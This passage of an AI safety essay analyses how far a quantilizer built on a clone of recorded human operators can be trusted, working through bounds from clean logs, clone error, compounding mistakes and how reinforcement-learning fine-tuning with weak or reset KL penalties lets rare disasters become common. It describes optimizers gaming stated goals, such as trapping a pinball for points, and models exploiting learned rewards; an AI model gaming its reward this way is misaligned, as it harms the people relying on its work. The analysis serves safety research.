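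Developers might try to pool actions only from people with clean records. Suppose a typical administrator does 5,000 jobs a year and causes a disaster once in a million jobs, while a reckless one causes disasters ten times as often. After a year, 99.5% of the typical administrators and 95% of the reckless ones have a clean record. After ten years, 61% of the reckless ones still do. Near misses are more common and would separate the two groups sooner, if the company recorded them.

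### What a clean log proves

Suppose a log covers n independent tasks, each with the same unknown chance p of a disaster, and that no disaster occurred. The probability of such a clean log is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls below 5% once pn exceeds 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n. If one disaster occurred, the limit is about 4.7/n.

For a million clean tasks, the limit is 3 in a million. A quantilizer that selects whole tasks with q = 0.01 can multiply this by 100, to 3 in 10,000 per task. Over 10,000 tasks, the records are therefore consistent with up to three expected disasters. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the records can't show that.

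Smaller collections provide much less evidence of safety. The table is based on the assumption that nothing in them led to a disaster, and it does not account for most of the tasks being staged.

| Clean record | Upper limit for the base | With q = 0.1 | With q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 sessions (Jiang and colleagues) | 7.6% | 76% | No limit |
| 560 person-days (Shaikh and colleagues) | 0.53% | 5.3% | 53% |
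| 22,625 tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 0.013% | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 tasks (imagined log) | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% |

Developers need about 3/(qr) clean tasks to show that the quantilizer's disaster rate is at most r. With q = 0.01 and a target of one disaster in a million tasks, that is 300 million tasks. At 5,000 tasks per person per year, 60,000 people would need a year to produce them. Entrepreneur reports that Meta's cut of 8,000 jobs was 10% of its headcount, which would leave about 72,000 people, so the whole company would need about ten months. A program on the scale of Meta's could therefore collect enough tasks, but a research team paying annotators could not.

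Someone also has to decide what counts as one task, since people at work don't mark where one ends and the next begins. Jiang and colleagues' method could help. On their shuffled sessions of 2 to 15 tasks, it miscounted the tasks by about half a task on average. Real work is probably harder to divide, because related tasks blend into one another.

Engineers can sometimes improve on 3/n by breaking a disaster into steps. Suppose an administrator wipes the wrong database only if she types the wrong server name and then confirms the warning without reading it. If each slip happens once in 1,000 jobs and the two are independent, the disaster happens once in a million jobs, and a log of tens of thousands of jobs is enough to measure how often each slip happens. But a tired administrator is likely to make both slips, and a quantilizer may also favor both if skipping checks saves time and the goal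 rewards speed.

### Applying the bound to human drivers

Estimates of base harm are unusually good for driving because authorities count road deaths nationwide. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that about 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. That is about one death per 8 million ten-mile trips.

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 selects among whole trips as people drive them. The bound allows up to 120 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one in 83,000 trips. If all American driving worked this way, up to 3.9 million people could die in a year. With q = 0.1, up to 390,000 could die.

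These are upper limits, and how close a quantilizer comes to them depends on its goal. The best 1% of trips may be quite gentle if the goal is to use less fuel, but they will include a lot of speeding if the goal is to arrive early.

Developers could choose their drivers more carefully, but this would offset only a small part of the increase. Drunk drivers are involved in roughly 30% of American road deaths. Excluding all of those deaths would lower the rate from 1.2 to about 0.84, and the quantilizer could still multiply that by 100. To return to the ordinary human rate at q = 0.01, the drivers in the base would have to be 100 times safer than average. Confirming that from logs alone would take about 25 billion miles without a death.

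### Harm that the count misses

The 3/n limit assumes that the new tasks resemble the old ones, that the clone behaves like the people in the log, and that the tasks are independent. In practice, disasters on different tasks often share a cause. Suppose the million tasks come from 200 offices, and a disaster depends mainly on whether an office's backups work. For that kind of disaster, the log contains closer to 200 trials than a million. The upper limit becomes 1.5%, and dividing it by q = 0.01 gives a bound of 150%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

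For a disaster to reach the record, somebody also has to notice it and connect it to the task. If only one disaster in ten is recorded, a clean log puts the upper limit on the disaster rate at 30/n instead of 3/n. The worst disasters may be the most likely to be missing from the record. A company that loses all its data may lose its logs too, and one that goes bankrupt has nobody left to share them.

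The number of disasters in a log also gives little information about their size. Suppose a mistake happens once in ten million tasks and costs $1 billion. A log of a million tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. But its average cost is $100 per task, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise this to $10,000. Developers can use a log with no disasters to put an upper limit on the average cost only if they know the largest possible loss. If no mistake can cost more than L, and a log of n tasks contains no disasters, the 95% upper limit on their average cost per task is about 3L/n, and the limit for the quantilizer is about 3L/(qn).

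Delays in harm appearing reduce the amount of usable data. When harm takes a year to appear, as it may after someone deletes an old backup, the most recent year of the log provides no evidence of it. A company with 18 months of records then has six months of evidence. If it also changes its software every year, those six months of tasks were done on a system it no longer uses.

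## Gaps in the recorded situations

A million jobs without a disaster are good evidence about the people who did them. But a quantilizer selects actions from a clone of those people, which may act differently from them, especially in situations that are rare or missing in the log. The quantilizer can multiply the harm from that difference by 1/q, just as it can with the harm in the record.

### Adding the clone's error to the bound

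Let D now stand for the operators' own distribution over actions, and B for the clone's. The total variation between them is

ε = ½ Σ |B(a) − D(a)|,

where the sum runs over all actions. This is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. If ε is 0.01, no kind of accident is more than one percentage point likelier under the clone than under the operators.

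Now score harm from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). The clone can be more harmful than the operators only by moving probability from less harmful actions to more harmful ones. It moves at most ε in total, so

E_B[c] ≤ E_D[c] + ε.

The quantilizer multiplies the clone's harm by at most 1/q, which gives

E_Q[c] ≤ (E_D[c] + ε)/q.

If the operators' average harm is one in a million, and ε and q are both 0.01, the bound is 1.0001. Harm can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Better operators wouldn't help, because the bound would still be 1 even if they never did any harm.

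A quantilizer can do as much harm as the formula allows. In an earlier example, administrators never wiped the customer database, but their clone did so once in 1,000 jobs, so ε is 0.001. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the formula gives a limit of one wipe in ten jobs, and the quantilizer will reach that limit if wiping scores best.

With operators this careful, ε would have to be at most one in a million to keep the clone's error from more than doubling the bound. Developers have no practical way to confirm such a small error. They can estimate the KL divergence of the operators from the clone by testing how well the clone predicts recordings kept out of its training, if they also know how unpredictable the operators are. Since ε is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, they would have to show that the divergence is below 2 × 10^−12 nats. No real log is large enough for that, and the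 result would apply only to situations like those in the log.

### Missing situations, actions and recoveries

Some situations, such as the backup service going offline at night, never came up during recording. Suppose they occur in a share m of jobs, and the clone might do anything in them. If outside events cause them, the quantilizer doesn't make them more common, and they add at most m to the average harm. But if the system's own actions lead to them, a quantilizer that selects whole jobs can make them up to 1/q times as common. For example, a service that fails by itself in one job in 1,000 adds at most 0.1%, while a shortcut that leads the clone into an unrecorded situation once in 1,000 jobs can add 10% at q = 0.01.

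In other cases the log covers the situation, but nobody took a particular action. They may have avoided it because it was dangerous, or it may never have occurred to them, and the log looks the same either way. A quantilizer with the operators' true distribution as its base would never choose this action, but a neural network trained as a clone normally gives every available action at least a little probability.

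Carey proves that a system loses its guarantee if it gives any probability to an action outside the demonstrations. The implicit reward, the part of the designer's goal that the system never sees, could be −M for this action and 0 for all others. The demonstrators never take the action, so they lose no implicit reward, and their demonstrations count as adequate however large M is. The system sometimes takes it, so its expected loss grows without limit as M grows. The bound with ε avoids this only because it caps harm at 1.

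Logs also tend to lack recoveries, because careful operators seldom enter dangerous states. A driver who has kept to the middle of the lane for 100,000 miles leaves no record of how to steer back from the shoulder. High stakes widen this gap in operational records, because people with a lot to lose stay further away from danger. Staged demonstrations can include more recoveries. For example, airline pilots practice engine failures in simulators, and a few days of those sessions contain more recoveries than years of routine flights.

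### How small errors compound

A clone can also create unfamiliar situations for itself through small errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let δ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's at a given step, averaged over the situations that the expert reaches. In a task with T steps that each cost between 0 and 1, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

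T²δ.

The probability that the clone makes an error during the task is at most Tδ. After its first error, the clone may be in a situation the expert never encountered, and it can then go wrong at every one of the remaining steps, up to T of them.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that in some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of T. Its example is a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. A clone that tracks whether a power line is live by copying its own last entry would have the same problem, because one wrong entry makes all the later ones wrong until a second error cancels it. With an error rate of one in 1,000 over 100 steps, the formula in the example gives an average of 4.7 wrong entries, compared with 0.1 if errors did not carry forward.

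If a quantilizer selects whole jobs, ε is the chance that a job contains any error, which can be as large as Tδ. If a job takes 2,000 clicks and the clone errs once in 10,000 clicks, ε may be 0.2. Keeping the clone's error from adding more than 1% to the harm at q = 0.01 would require the clone to differ from the operators in at most one click in 20 million.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reached a more encouraging result, which Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) describe in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. If developers train the clone with the log loss, the usual measure for predicting text, longer tasks need not make imitation worse. A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the operators follow one of N possible rules with no randomness, and developers choose any rule that fits all n recorded jobs. A rule that departs from the operators'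 behavior in more than a share ε of jobs has a chance of at most e^(−εn) of fitting them all. Adding this up over the N rules gives, with 95% confidence,

ε ≤ (ln N + 3)/n.

The formula depends on the number of jobs, not their length, and that number has to be very large. If writing down a rule takes 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693, and a million jobs guarantee an ε of 0.0007. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could still do harm in 7% of jobs. Reducing ε to one in a million would take about 700 million jobs. The guarantee also requires that the operators' rule be among the candidates and that the new jobs be of the same kind as the old ones.

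### When actions are continuous

The argument above requires the clone to match the operators' actions exactly. It can do this when the action is opening or closing a switch, but not when it is turning a steering wheel by 2.137 degrees. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example of learning a smooth function from n perfect samples. The average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the chance of getting a new value exactly right remains zero however large n is. Total variation counts every near miss as a complete miss, so even if the clone's errors are always tiny, ε is 1 and the bound is useless.

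Tiny errors can do harm even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die out quickly. Simchowitz and colleagues construct stable systems with smooth, predictable experts and prove that a clone that is also smooth and predictable can do far worse than you would expect from its error on the expert's data. The gap grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a ceiling. Over 200 steps, this is a factor of about 17,000.

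The proof uses pairs of systems that are indistinguishable in the demonstrations, so the clone has no information about which one it is in. Each expert keeps their own system stable, but the same behavior would make the other system unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. Whatever the clone does to imitate them, its small errors grow in one of the two systems. In a simulation of a similar system, doing nothing and acting at random both produced larger errors at first but ended up better than every trained clone.

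These are worst cases, and the paper also describes ways to avoid them. Clones that commit to several actions at a time did better in the simulation, as did those that used a more flexible kind of randomness. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert's data are spread out enough around the usual path. But if the system itself is unstable, in some cases no method that learns only from demonstrations can prevent the errors from growing exponentially.

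The need for spread-out data is a problem for anyone who wants to clone very precise people, because their data is the narrowest. This need matters less for office software, where most actions are choices from a list, than for vehicles, ventilators or drug doses.

### A car that drifts

Suppose a cloned driver steers slightly too far to the right. The view from the car now differs a little from anything in the recordings, so the next steering command is a little worse and the car drifts further. To find this problem, developers need a closed-loop test, where the clone's own actions determine what it sees next. An open-loop test won't reveal it, because the clone only predicts what the driver did in each recorded frame.

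*From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) compares ways of learning to drive from recorded data. Its cloned driver had a low error on recordings it had not been trained on but did poorly in closed loop. The paper attributes this to overfitting (learning the details of the training data too closely) and compounding errors.

*LaWanle* (2026) reports that most further training of driving models after the cloning stage still uses situations from the logs rather than situations the model reached through its own driving. It also cites tests of rare, dangerous events in which good open-loop results did not carry over to closed loop.

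*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a driving simulator experiment in which the researchers treated coverage as the main limit on cloning. They deliberately kept the model small and moved from a tiny set of demonstrations to systematically generated routes. They consider a low error on recorded data necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

The death rate among human drivers does not limit the clone's death rate. The clone could crash thousands of times more often than the drivers it imitates, and the quantilizer's 1/q factor would multiply the clone's rate.

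### Treatments that nobody gave

In medicine, one recent system comes close to quantilizing over a clone. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate how clinicians treated sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They used MIMIC-III, an older version of the hospital database described earlier. Every four hours, the model chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The system draws N options from the model, and a separate program, the critic, picks the one it estimates will lead to the best long-term outcome for the patient. This selection makes no option more than N times as likely as it was under the model.

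The model gives some probability to all 25 combinations, including any that clinicians never used for patients in a similar condition. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the records may not cover the selected treatment, even though the options are drawn from the model. The critic has to extrapolate from other cases to evaluate such a treatment. If it greatly overestimates the benefit, the method will select that treatment whenever it is among the options.

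For example, suppose the model gives a 0.5% probability to a dangerous combination that the critic always ranks first. With N = 20, the combination comes up in about 9.5% of decisions. Over three days of four-hourly decisions, the patient has about an 84% chance of getting it at least once. Pei and colleagues reduce this risk by preferring options on which the critic's two internal estimates agree. This should help, although two estimates based on the same records may both be wrong in the same way.

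For patients kept out of training, the system's treatments had an estimated advantage over the clinicians' of 0.214 on the study's outcome scale (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). This estimate also comes from old records, since no patient received the system's treatments. It is therefore least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, which are the ones where a safety estimate matters most.

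### Quantilizing over human play

Carey's 2019 experiments are a rare direct test of a quantilizer whose base is recorded human actions. He used three simple games in which the stated goal differed from the true one. In *Mountain Car*, where a car must climb out of a valley to a finish line, the stated goal was to be as far to the right as possible. In *Hopper*, where a one-legged figure must hop forward without falling, the stated goal was to lean forward. In *Video Pinball*, the stated goal was the game's own score, and the true goal was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely and earn points.

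Carey ranked the recorded rounds by the stated goal, kept the top fraction, and trained a clone on them. He compared this clone with one trained on all the rounds and with an optimizer, a system that learned by trial and error to maximize the stated goal.

| Game | Recorded rounds | Top 1% | What the optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with the plain clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mountain Car* | 901 | 9 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
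| *Hopper* | 3,835 | 38 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
| *Video Pinball* | 380 | 4 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers achieved the true goal better than the optimizer in all three games. This is encouraging, but plain imitation, which involves no selection, also avoided the optimizer's tricks. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one game.

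The theory favored a different game, *Video Pinball*. It was the only one of the three that met the condition that the unstated part of the goal can only subtract, so only it had a guarantee. Quantilizing may not have helped there because there was too little data. The top 1% of 380 rounds is about four rounds, very little for training an image-reading network. *Hopper* had about ten times as much data.

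It isn't entirely clear which values of q Carey tested. His description of the methods gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, while the caption of the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. His discussion of *Hopper* refers to q = 0.01, so he evidently used that value at least there. He trained each system only five times, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

Carey filtered the records before cloning them, which changes how the clone's error enters the bound. If ε_q is the error of a clone trained on only the top fraction q of the records, its harm is at most

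E_D[c]/q + ε_q.

Filtering the records before training stops the quantilizer from multiplying the clone's error by 1/q, but it leaves the clone with less data. Suppose training on all the records gives an error of 0.01. If the error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, training on only the top 1% raises it to 1, so filtering first has no benefit. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, it rises only to 0.1.

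Filtering first has another weakness when outcomes depend on luck. The top 1% of recorded rounds will include rounds in which someone took a foolish risk and got away with it. A clone trained on these rounds learns to take the same risks but can't count on the same luck, so it may do more harm than the formula allows.

### Collecting corrections

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell deal with compounding errors by collecting data in the situations that the clone itself gets into. In their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an expert first demonstrates the task and developers train a clone. They let the clone act, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labels to the data, train a new clone, and repeat the process. If the expert can quickly recover from a typical mistake, the extra cost then grows in proportion to T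 instead of T². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested the method on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*

This supplies the missing recoveries and some of the missing situations. But the experts who label the situations only state what they would do, without having to do it or live with the result, so their labels have the same weakness as the written answers in the shock experiment. Professional advice about a drifting car is probably more reliable than those answers, but it isn't an operational record. A driver who takes the wheel has something at stake, but only because the developers have let the clone get into real danger.

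Developers also need to collect corrections while the quantilizer is acting, because selecting high-scoring actions may lead it to situations that the plain clone almost never reaches.

Human corrections are difficult to collect in large numbers, as *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes for driving, and some researchers now use a machine as the teacher. *OPTED* (2026) takes a driving model trained on human demonstrations and has an automated teacher label the situations it reaches, which avoids much of the work of simulating what the cameras would see. According to *LaWanle*, the teacher learned to drive through reinforcement learning. Its labels may improve the model's driving, but the base is then no longer a record of human behavior, and developers would have to establish separately that the teacher is safe. *LaWanle* also describes RoaD, a method that stays closer to what people did by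 guiding the model back toward the path the human driver took.

Another way to get recoveries is to add noise to some of the expert's actions, a practice Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyze in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. This gives the clone examples of how to correct the errors most likely to grow, which an undisturbed expert might never show. A power company could do this in a simulator but hardly on a live grid, so these recoveries would come from staged demonstrations.

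### Restricting the choice to well-covered actions

Developers can leave a gap unfilled and stop the system from favoring actions that have too few records. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, using records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They divide the patients' recorded conditions into clusters and count how often clinicians took each action in each cluster. An action must reach a minimum count of 5, 10 or 15 before the system may choose it more often than the clinicians did. Actions below the minimum keep the probability they had in the records.

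This restriction reduced the learning method's disagreement with the clinicians' actions by 71%, and the estimated value of the treatment was still 1.28 units higher than under imitation. As in the sepsis study, the estimates come from old records.

The method is a reasonable protection against choosing an action because of a wild guess about its benefits, but it provides weaker evidence that the action is safe. If clinicians took an action 15 times and nothing went wrong, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 18%. After five times, it could be 45%. These figures assume that each use is independent, although many may involve the same child.

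The counts can also fail to reveal some gaps. The system adjusts four controls and checks each one separately, so it may choose a combination of four changes that no clinician ever made together. It also assigns each patient to the nearest cluster, however far away that is, so a child unlike any of the 78 would be given the counts of children in a different condition. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) addresses unfamiliar conditions with a "guardian" meant to keep the treatment from leading patients into states that the clinical data don't cover. This is useful because a series of common actions can still lead to a condition that nobody recorded, but it can't help a patient who arrives in such a condition.

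A quantilizer could use a similar restriction by raising the probability only of actions with enough examples. It would lose the benefit of good but unusual actions, which may include many of the highest-scoring ones.

### Handing control back

When too few examples support any of the actions, the ECMO system falls back on its estimate of what clinicians do. That estimate comes from the same sparse records, so it is least reliable in the cases where the system uses it. If the system handed control to an actual clinician instead, the clinician could examine the child, call a colleague, or reason from physiology about a case nobody has seen. The pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues hands control to a person when its plausible rules disagree.

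A system that hands over control must recognize the gap early enough for a person to act. A driver who gets the wheel two seconds before a collision can do little to prevent it. For slower work, such as freeing disk space, a wait of several hours may do almost no harm, so the system can ask about any situation that looks even slightly unusual.

Each handover also gives the developers a record of someone doing real work in a situation that the log lacked. If the system hands over one job in 1,000, a million jobs produce 1,000 such records. But an operator who does only these jobs gets little routine practice and may handle them worse than the people in the original log would have.

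## What reinforcement-learning fine-tuning does to the guarantee

A quantilizer selects among the clone's samples without changing the clone. Developers who want a capable agent usually start with the clone and train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts, and the cycle repeats for thousands of steps.

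Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning does not itself take into account how often the people in the records took an action. An action that they took once in a million jobs can become slightly more likely at each training step until the model takes it every time. To prevent this, developers can add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually measured by KL divergence. The penalty gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, and many developers have weakened or dropped it.

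### A limit on the average and a limit on every action

In the server example, administrators wipe the customer database once in a million jobs, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. The quantilizer's density ratio to its base never exceeds 100, so its KL divergence from the base is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

But a policy can stay within 4.6 nats of the base and wipe the database far more often. Let p be the base probability of a disaster and x its probability under the new policy. The cheapest way to reach x is to leave all the other actions in their old proportions, which costs

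x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

If p is one in a million, a budget of 4.6 nats allows x to be about 0.38. The disaster is then 380,000 times more likely than under the base, but the average stays within the budget because the other 62% of jobs add almost nothing to it.

KL divergence is one of the Rényi divergences, which differ in how much weight they give to the largest density ratios. KL is the divergence of order 1, and the divergence of order infinity is the logarithm of the largest ratio. With a limit of 4.6 nats at order 2, the disaster could happen in at most 1% of jobs, compared with 38% under the KL limit and 0.01% for the quantilizer.

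In practice, developers seldom set a budget. They subtract λ times the KL divergence from the score, where λ is a coefficient they choose. The policy with the best total is then

P(a) = D(a) e^(U(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability grows exponentially with its score, which is dangerous if a disaster scores far above everything else. Wiping the database frees 900 GB, and the next best action frees 40. To keep wipes to one in 10,000 jobs, λ has to be about 195 GB per nat. The agent then frees an average of 5.4 GB per job, hardly more than the administrators' 5.1, while a quantilizer with the same rate of wipes frees about 40. If the developers lower λ to 100 to get more out of the agent, it wipes the database in 0.8% of jobs. At 50, it does so in 98%.

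A KL penalty is safer if the score has a ceiling. With scores between 0 and 1, no density ratio under the best policy exceeds e^(1/λ), so a λ of at least 0.22 would keep every ratio below 100.

### Training in rounds

Suppose the developers train a new model to reproduce a quantilizer's choices and use this model as the next base. Even if it reproduces them perfectly, the limits multiply. After k rounds,

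Q_k(a) ≤ D(a)/q^k,

so ten-to-one selection allows a density ratio of 10^k relative to the original operators. If the goal stays the same, k rounds have exactly the same effect as one quantilizer with a fraction of q^k. Each round looks mild because the developers compare it only with the one before.

A KL penalty weakens in a similar way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if developers replace the reference model after each round, the best policy in round i is the one that a penalty of λ/i relative to the original model would give. The table shows this for the server, assuming that each round of training reaches its optimum.

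| Rounds | Wipes, quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Wipes, KL penalty with λ = 195 GB per nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 4 | 1% | 99% |
| 6 | 100% | Almost 100% |

Replacing the reference is an established practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. One of the models, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, enough for 25 replacements before training ended.

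Developers reset the reference because a fixed one eventually stops the model from improving. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that the accumulated divergence dominates the objective after a few hundred steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a KL penalty but resets the reference from time to time so that training can continue longer. In the experiments on gradient regularization, resets also did better than weakening a fixed penalty on the equivalent schedule. Developers who want a capable model treat the stall as a fault to fix, but for someone who relies on the operators' record, it is a sign that the limit on divergence is working.

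Fine-tuning can slow each update and still keep the original reference. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) uses two KL terms, one measured from the previous version of the model and one from a fixed model trained on examples.

Many recipes also clip the density ratio, which is closer to a quantilizer's limit, but they measure the ratio against the model that produced the current batch of attempts, so changes can compound across updates. With an upper limit of 1.28 per update, a common setting, a word could become 100 times more likely after 19 updates. Clipping is not a strict limit even within one update, because it only removes the incentive to move the ratio further.

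### What recent recipes keep

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source system for training language models that leaves out the KL term, which penalizes moving away from the initial model. The paper argues that this restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from the initial model anyway. The system also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, because a model can learn to exploit errors in a learned reward. Such a rule works for mathematics, where it can compare two numbers, but no comparable rule can confirm that an administrator freed disk space without harming anyone.

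Other developers have since dropped the KL term too. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, removes it for the same model, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective by default. *DeepTool* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero for a model that uses tools while it reasons, which is closer to the work of a computer-use agent. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also trained language models and a robot policy without an explicit KL term.

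Some recipes still penalize divergence from a fixed starting model. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, does this to prevent over-optimization. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for materials science, does it to prevent degraded language and "exploitative outputs". *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) keeps a similar penalty. *PowerGenie* (2026), which designs power converters, raises the penalty coefficient when divergence exceeds a target and lowers it otherwise. This is close to a KL budget, but the coefficient is capped, so divergence can still exceed the target.

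A KL term can also measure divergence from a model other than the original. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the comparison method uses a KL term that measures divergence from the model that produced the latest attempts. The term was there for stability: without it, the method's errors increased during training when rewards were sparse. The models in those experiments trained from scratch, so there was no clone to stay close to.

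| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | None | None |
| *DeepTool* | 0 | No effect |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Latest model, replaced every 400 steps |
| *Target Policy Optimization* | 0.04 | Model that produced the current attempts |
| *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 | Frozen starting model |
| *PowerGenie* | Adjusts to meet a target | Frozen starting model |

Even recipes that keep the term often give it very little weight. *Through the Valley* (2025), a paper on training small models to reason, uses a coefficient of 0.0001. With a reward between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 0.1 allows a density ratio of about 22,000, which could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 2%. A coefficient of 0.001 allows a ratio of 10^434, which is effectively no limit. The comparison is rough because recipes scale their rewards differently, and some average the divergence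 over the words of an answer, which weakens the penalty further.

There is no single standard for using a KL term. The 2024 survey finds that most papers include one, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two further methods that do, one of which the Kimi team used to train a 72-billion-parameter model. But the reasons for keeping or dropping the term almost always concern performance and stability. A developer who trained a model to imitate grid operators and then fine-tuned it with one of the weaker methods could not use the operators' accident rate to set an upper limit on the agent's.

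### When the clone is overconfident

A penalty for leaving the clone is only useful if the clone is a good guide. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022), the clones control simulated robots, whose movements are continuous. For each situation, such a clone gives an average action and a variance σ², which is small when it is confident. Choosing an action at a distance d from the average adds roughly

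d²/(2σ²)

to the KL divergence. If the variance falls by a factor of ten, the penalty for the same movement is ten times larger.

Rudner and colleagues found that the variance of neural-network clones fell almost to zero away from the demonstrations, where the clones should have been less confident. The penalty then either became so large that training was unstable, or it pulled the agent toward the clone's guess, which may be a bad one.

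To isolate the cause, the researchers took a clone whose average actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance and lowered only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty grew sharply and the agent learned less or failed altogether.

In another test, a simulated five-fingered hand had to unlatch a door and pull it open, with 25 demonstrations to learn from. Every version of the clone had the same average actions, which alone opened the door about 80% of the time. When the variances came from standard neural-network methods, the trained agents reached at most 20% success and then got worse. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, the agent reached nearly 100%. On a different task with 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process increased the time for each round of training from 12 seconds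 to 47, which is practical.

The Gaussian process helps the agent learn, but it doesn't make the agent safe. Where its predictions are uncertain, its variance is high and the penalty is low, so the agent can explore freely. This is helpful for a simulated hand but would be dangerous on a power grid, where an agent should call an operator in a situation that nobody demonstrated. Freezing an overconfident clone doesn't help either, because nearly all its samples will be the same bad guess and a quantilizer will have nothing better to choose.

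The mathematical result applies to clones whose actions are continuous and follow a bell-shaped distribution. A clone that chooses among discrete actions can also be overconfident, but its penalty doesn't necessarily grow in the same way.

### Minecraft and Diplomacy

Two older projects fine-tuned agents while keeping them close to a clone of human actions. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) built an OpenAI agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. They used 1,962 hours of recorded play by contractors to train a model that infers key presses and mouse movements from video. They then used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online videos and trained a clone on the labeled videos.

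The clone could make simple items but not a diamond pickaxe, which often takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. After further cloning on videos of the early game and reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the clone's behavior, the agent made one in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people. Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 games, probably because the agent forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while learning to collect wood.

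The anchor was meant to preserve skills, and its form suits this purpose. Baker and colleagues penalized KL(D‖P), the divergence of the clone from the agent, which rises sharply when the agent drops old behavior but only slightly when it adds new behavior. If an agent wiped a database in 38% of jobs and otherwise acted like the clone, this divergence would be only about 0.48 nats, compared with 4.6 in the other direction.

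Baker and colleagues also designed the anchor to weaken during training, so that the agent could eventually maximize its reward, however much it had to differ from the clone. The anchor's coefficient began at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% per iteration, which halves it about every 1,400 iterations.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called Diplodocus by having it play against itself, with a penalty throughout for departing from a fixed model trained to imitate human play. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need each other's support to win. In the version Diplodocus played, players communicate only through their moves.

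Agents trained without this anchor drifted away from human play, including one that started as a model trained to imitate people. Diplodocus became much stronger while still predicting human moves well. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, its two versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, while an agent trained without human data scored 13%, close to an equal share of about 14%. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

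But the penalty on the agent's own moves was tiny. After the first turn, Diplodocus played with a λ of 0.0001, so the penalty for always playing a move that the anchor gave a one-in-a-million chance would be only 0.14 percentage points of its score. It also used larger values of λ, up to 0.1, when calculating how all the players would behave. The anchor therefore did more to help Diplodocus predict how people would play than to stop it from making unusual moves.

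In both games, an anchor of human actions was practical and improved performance. Neither project measured rare harm, and the people in the records had little to lose beyond a game. The results suggest that developers may have reasons unrelated to safety for keeping an anchor.

### Staying close without a penalty

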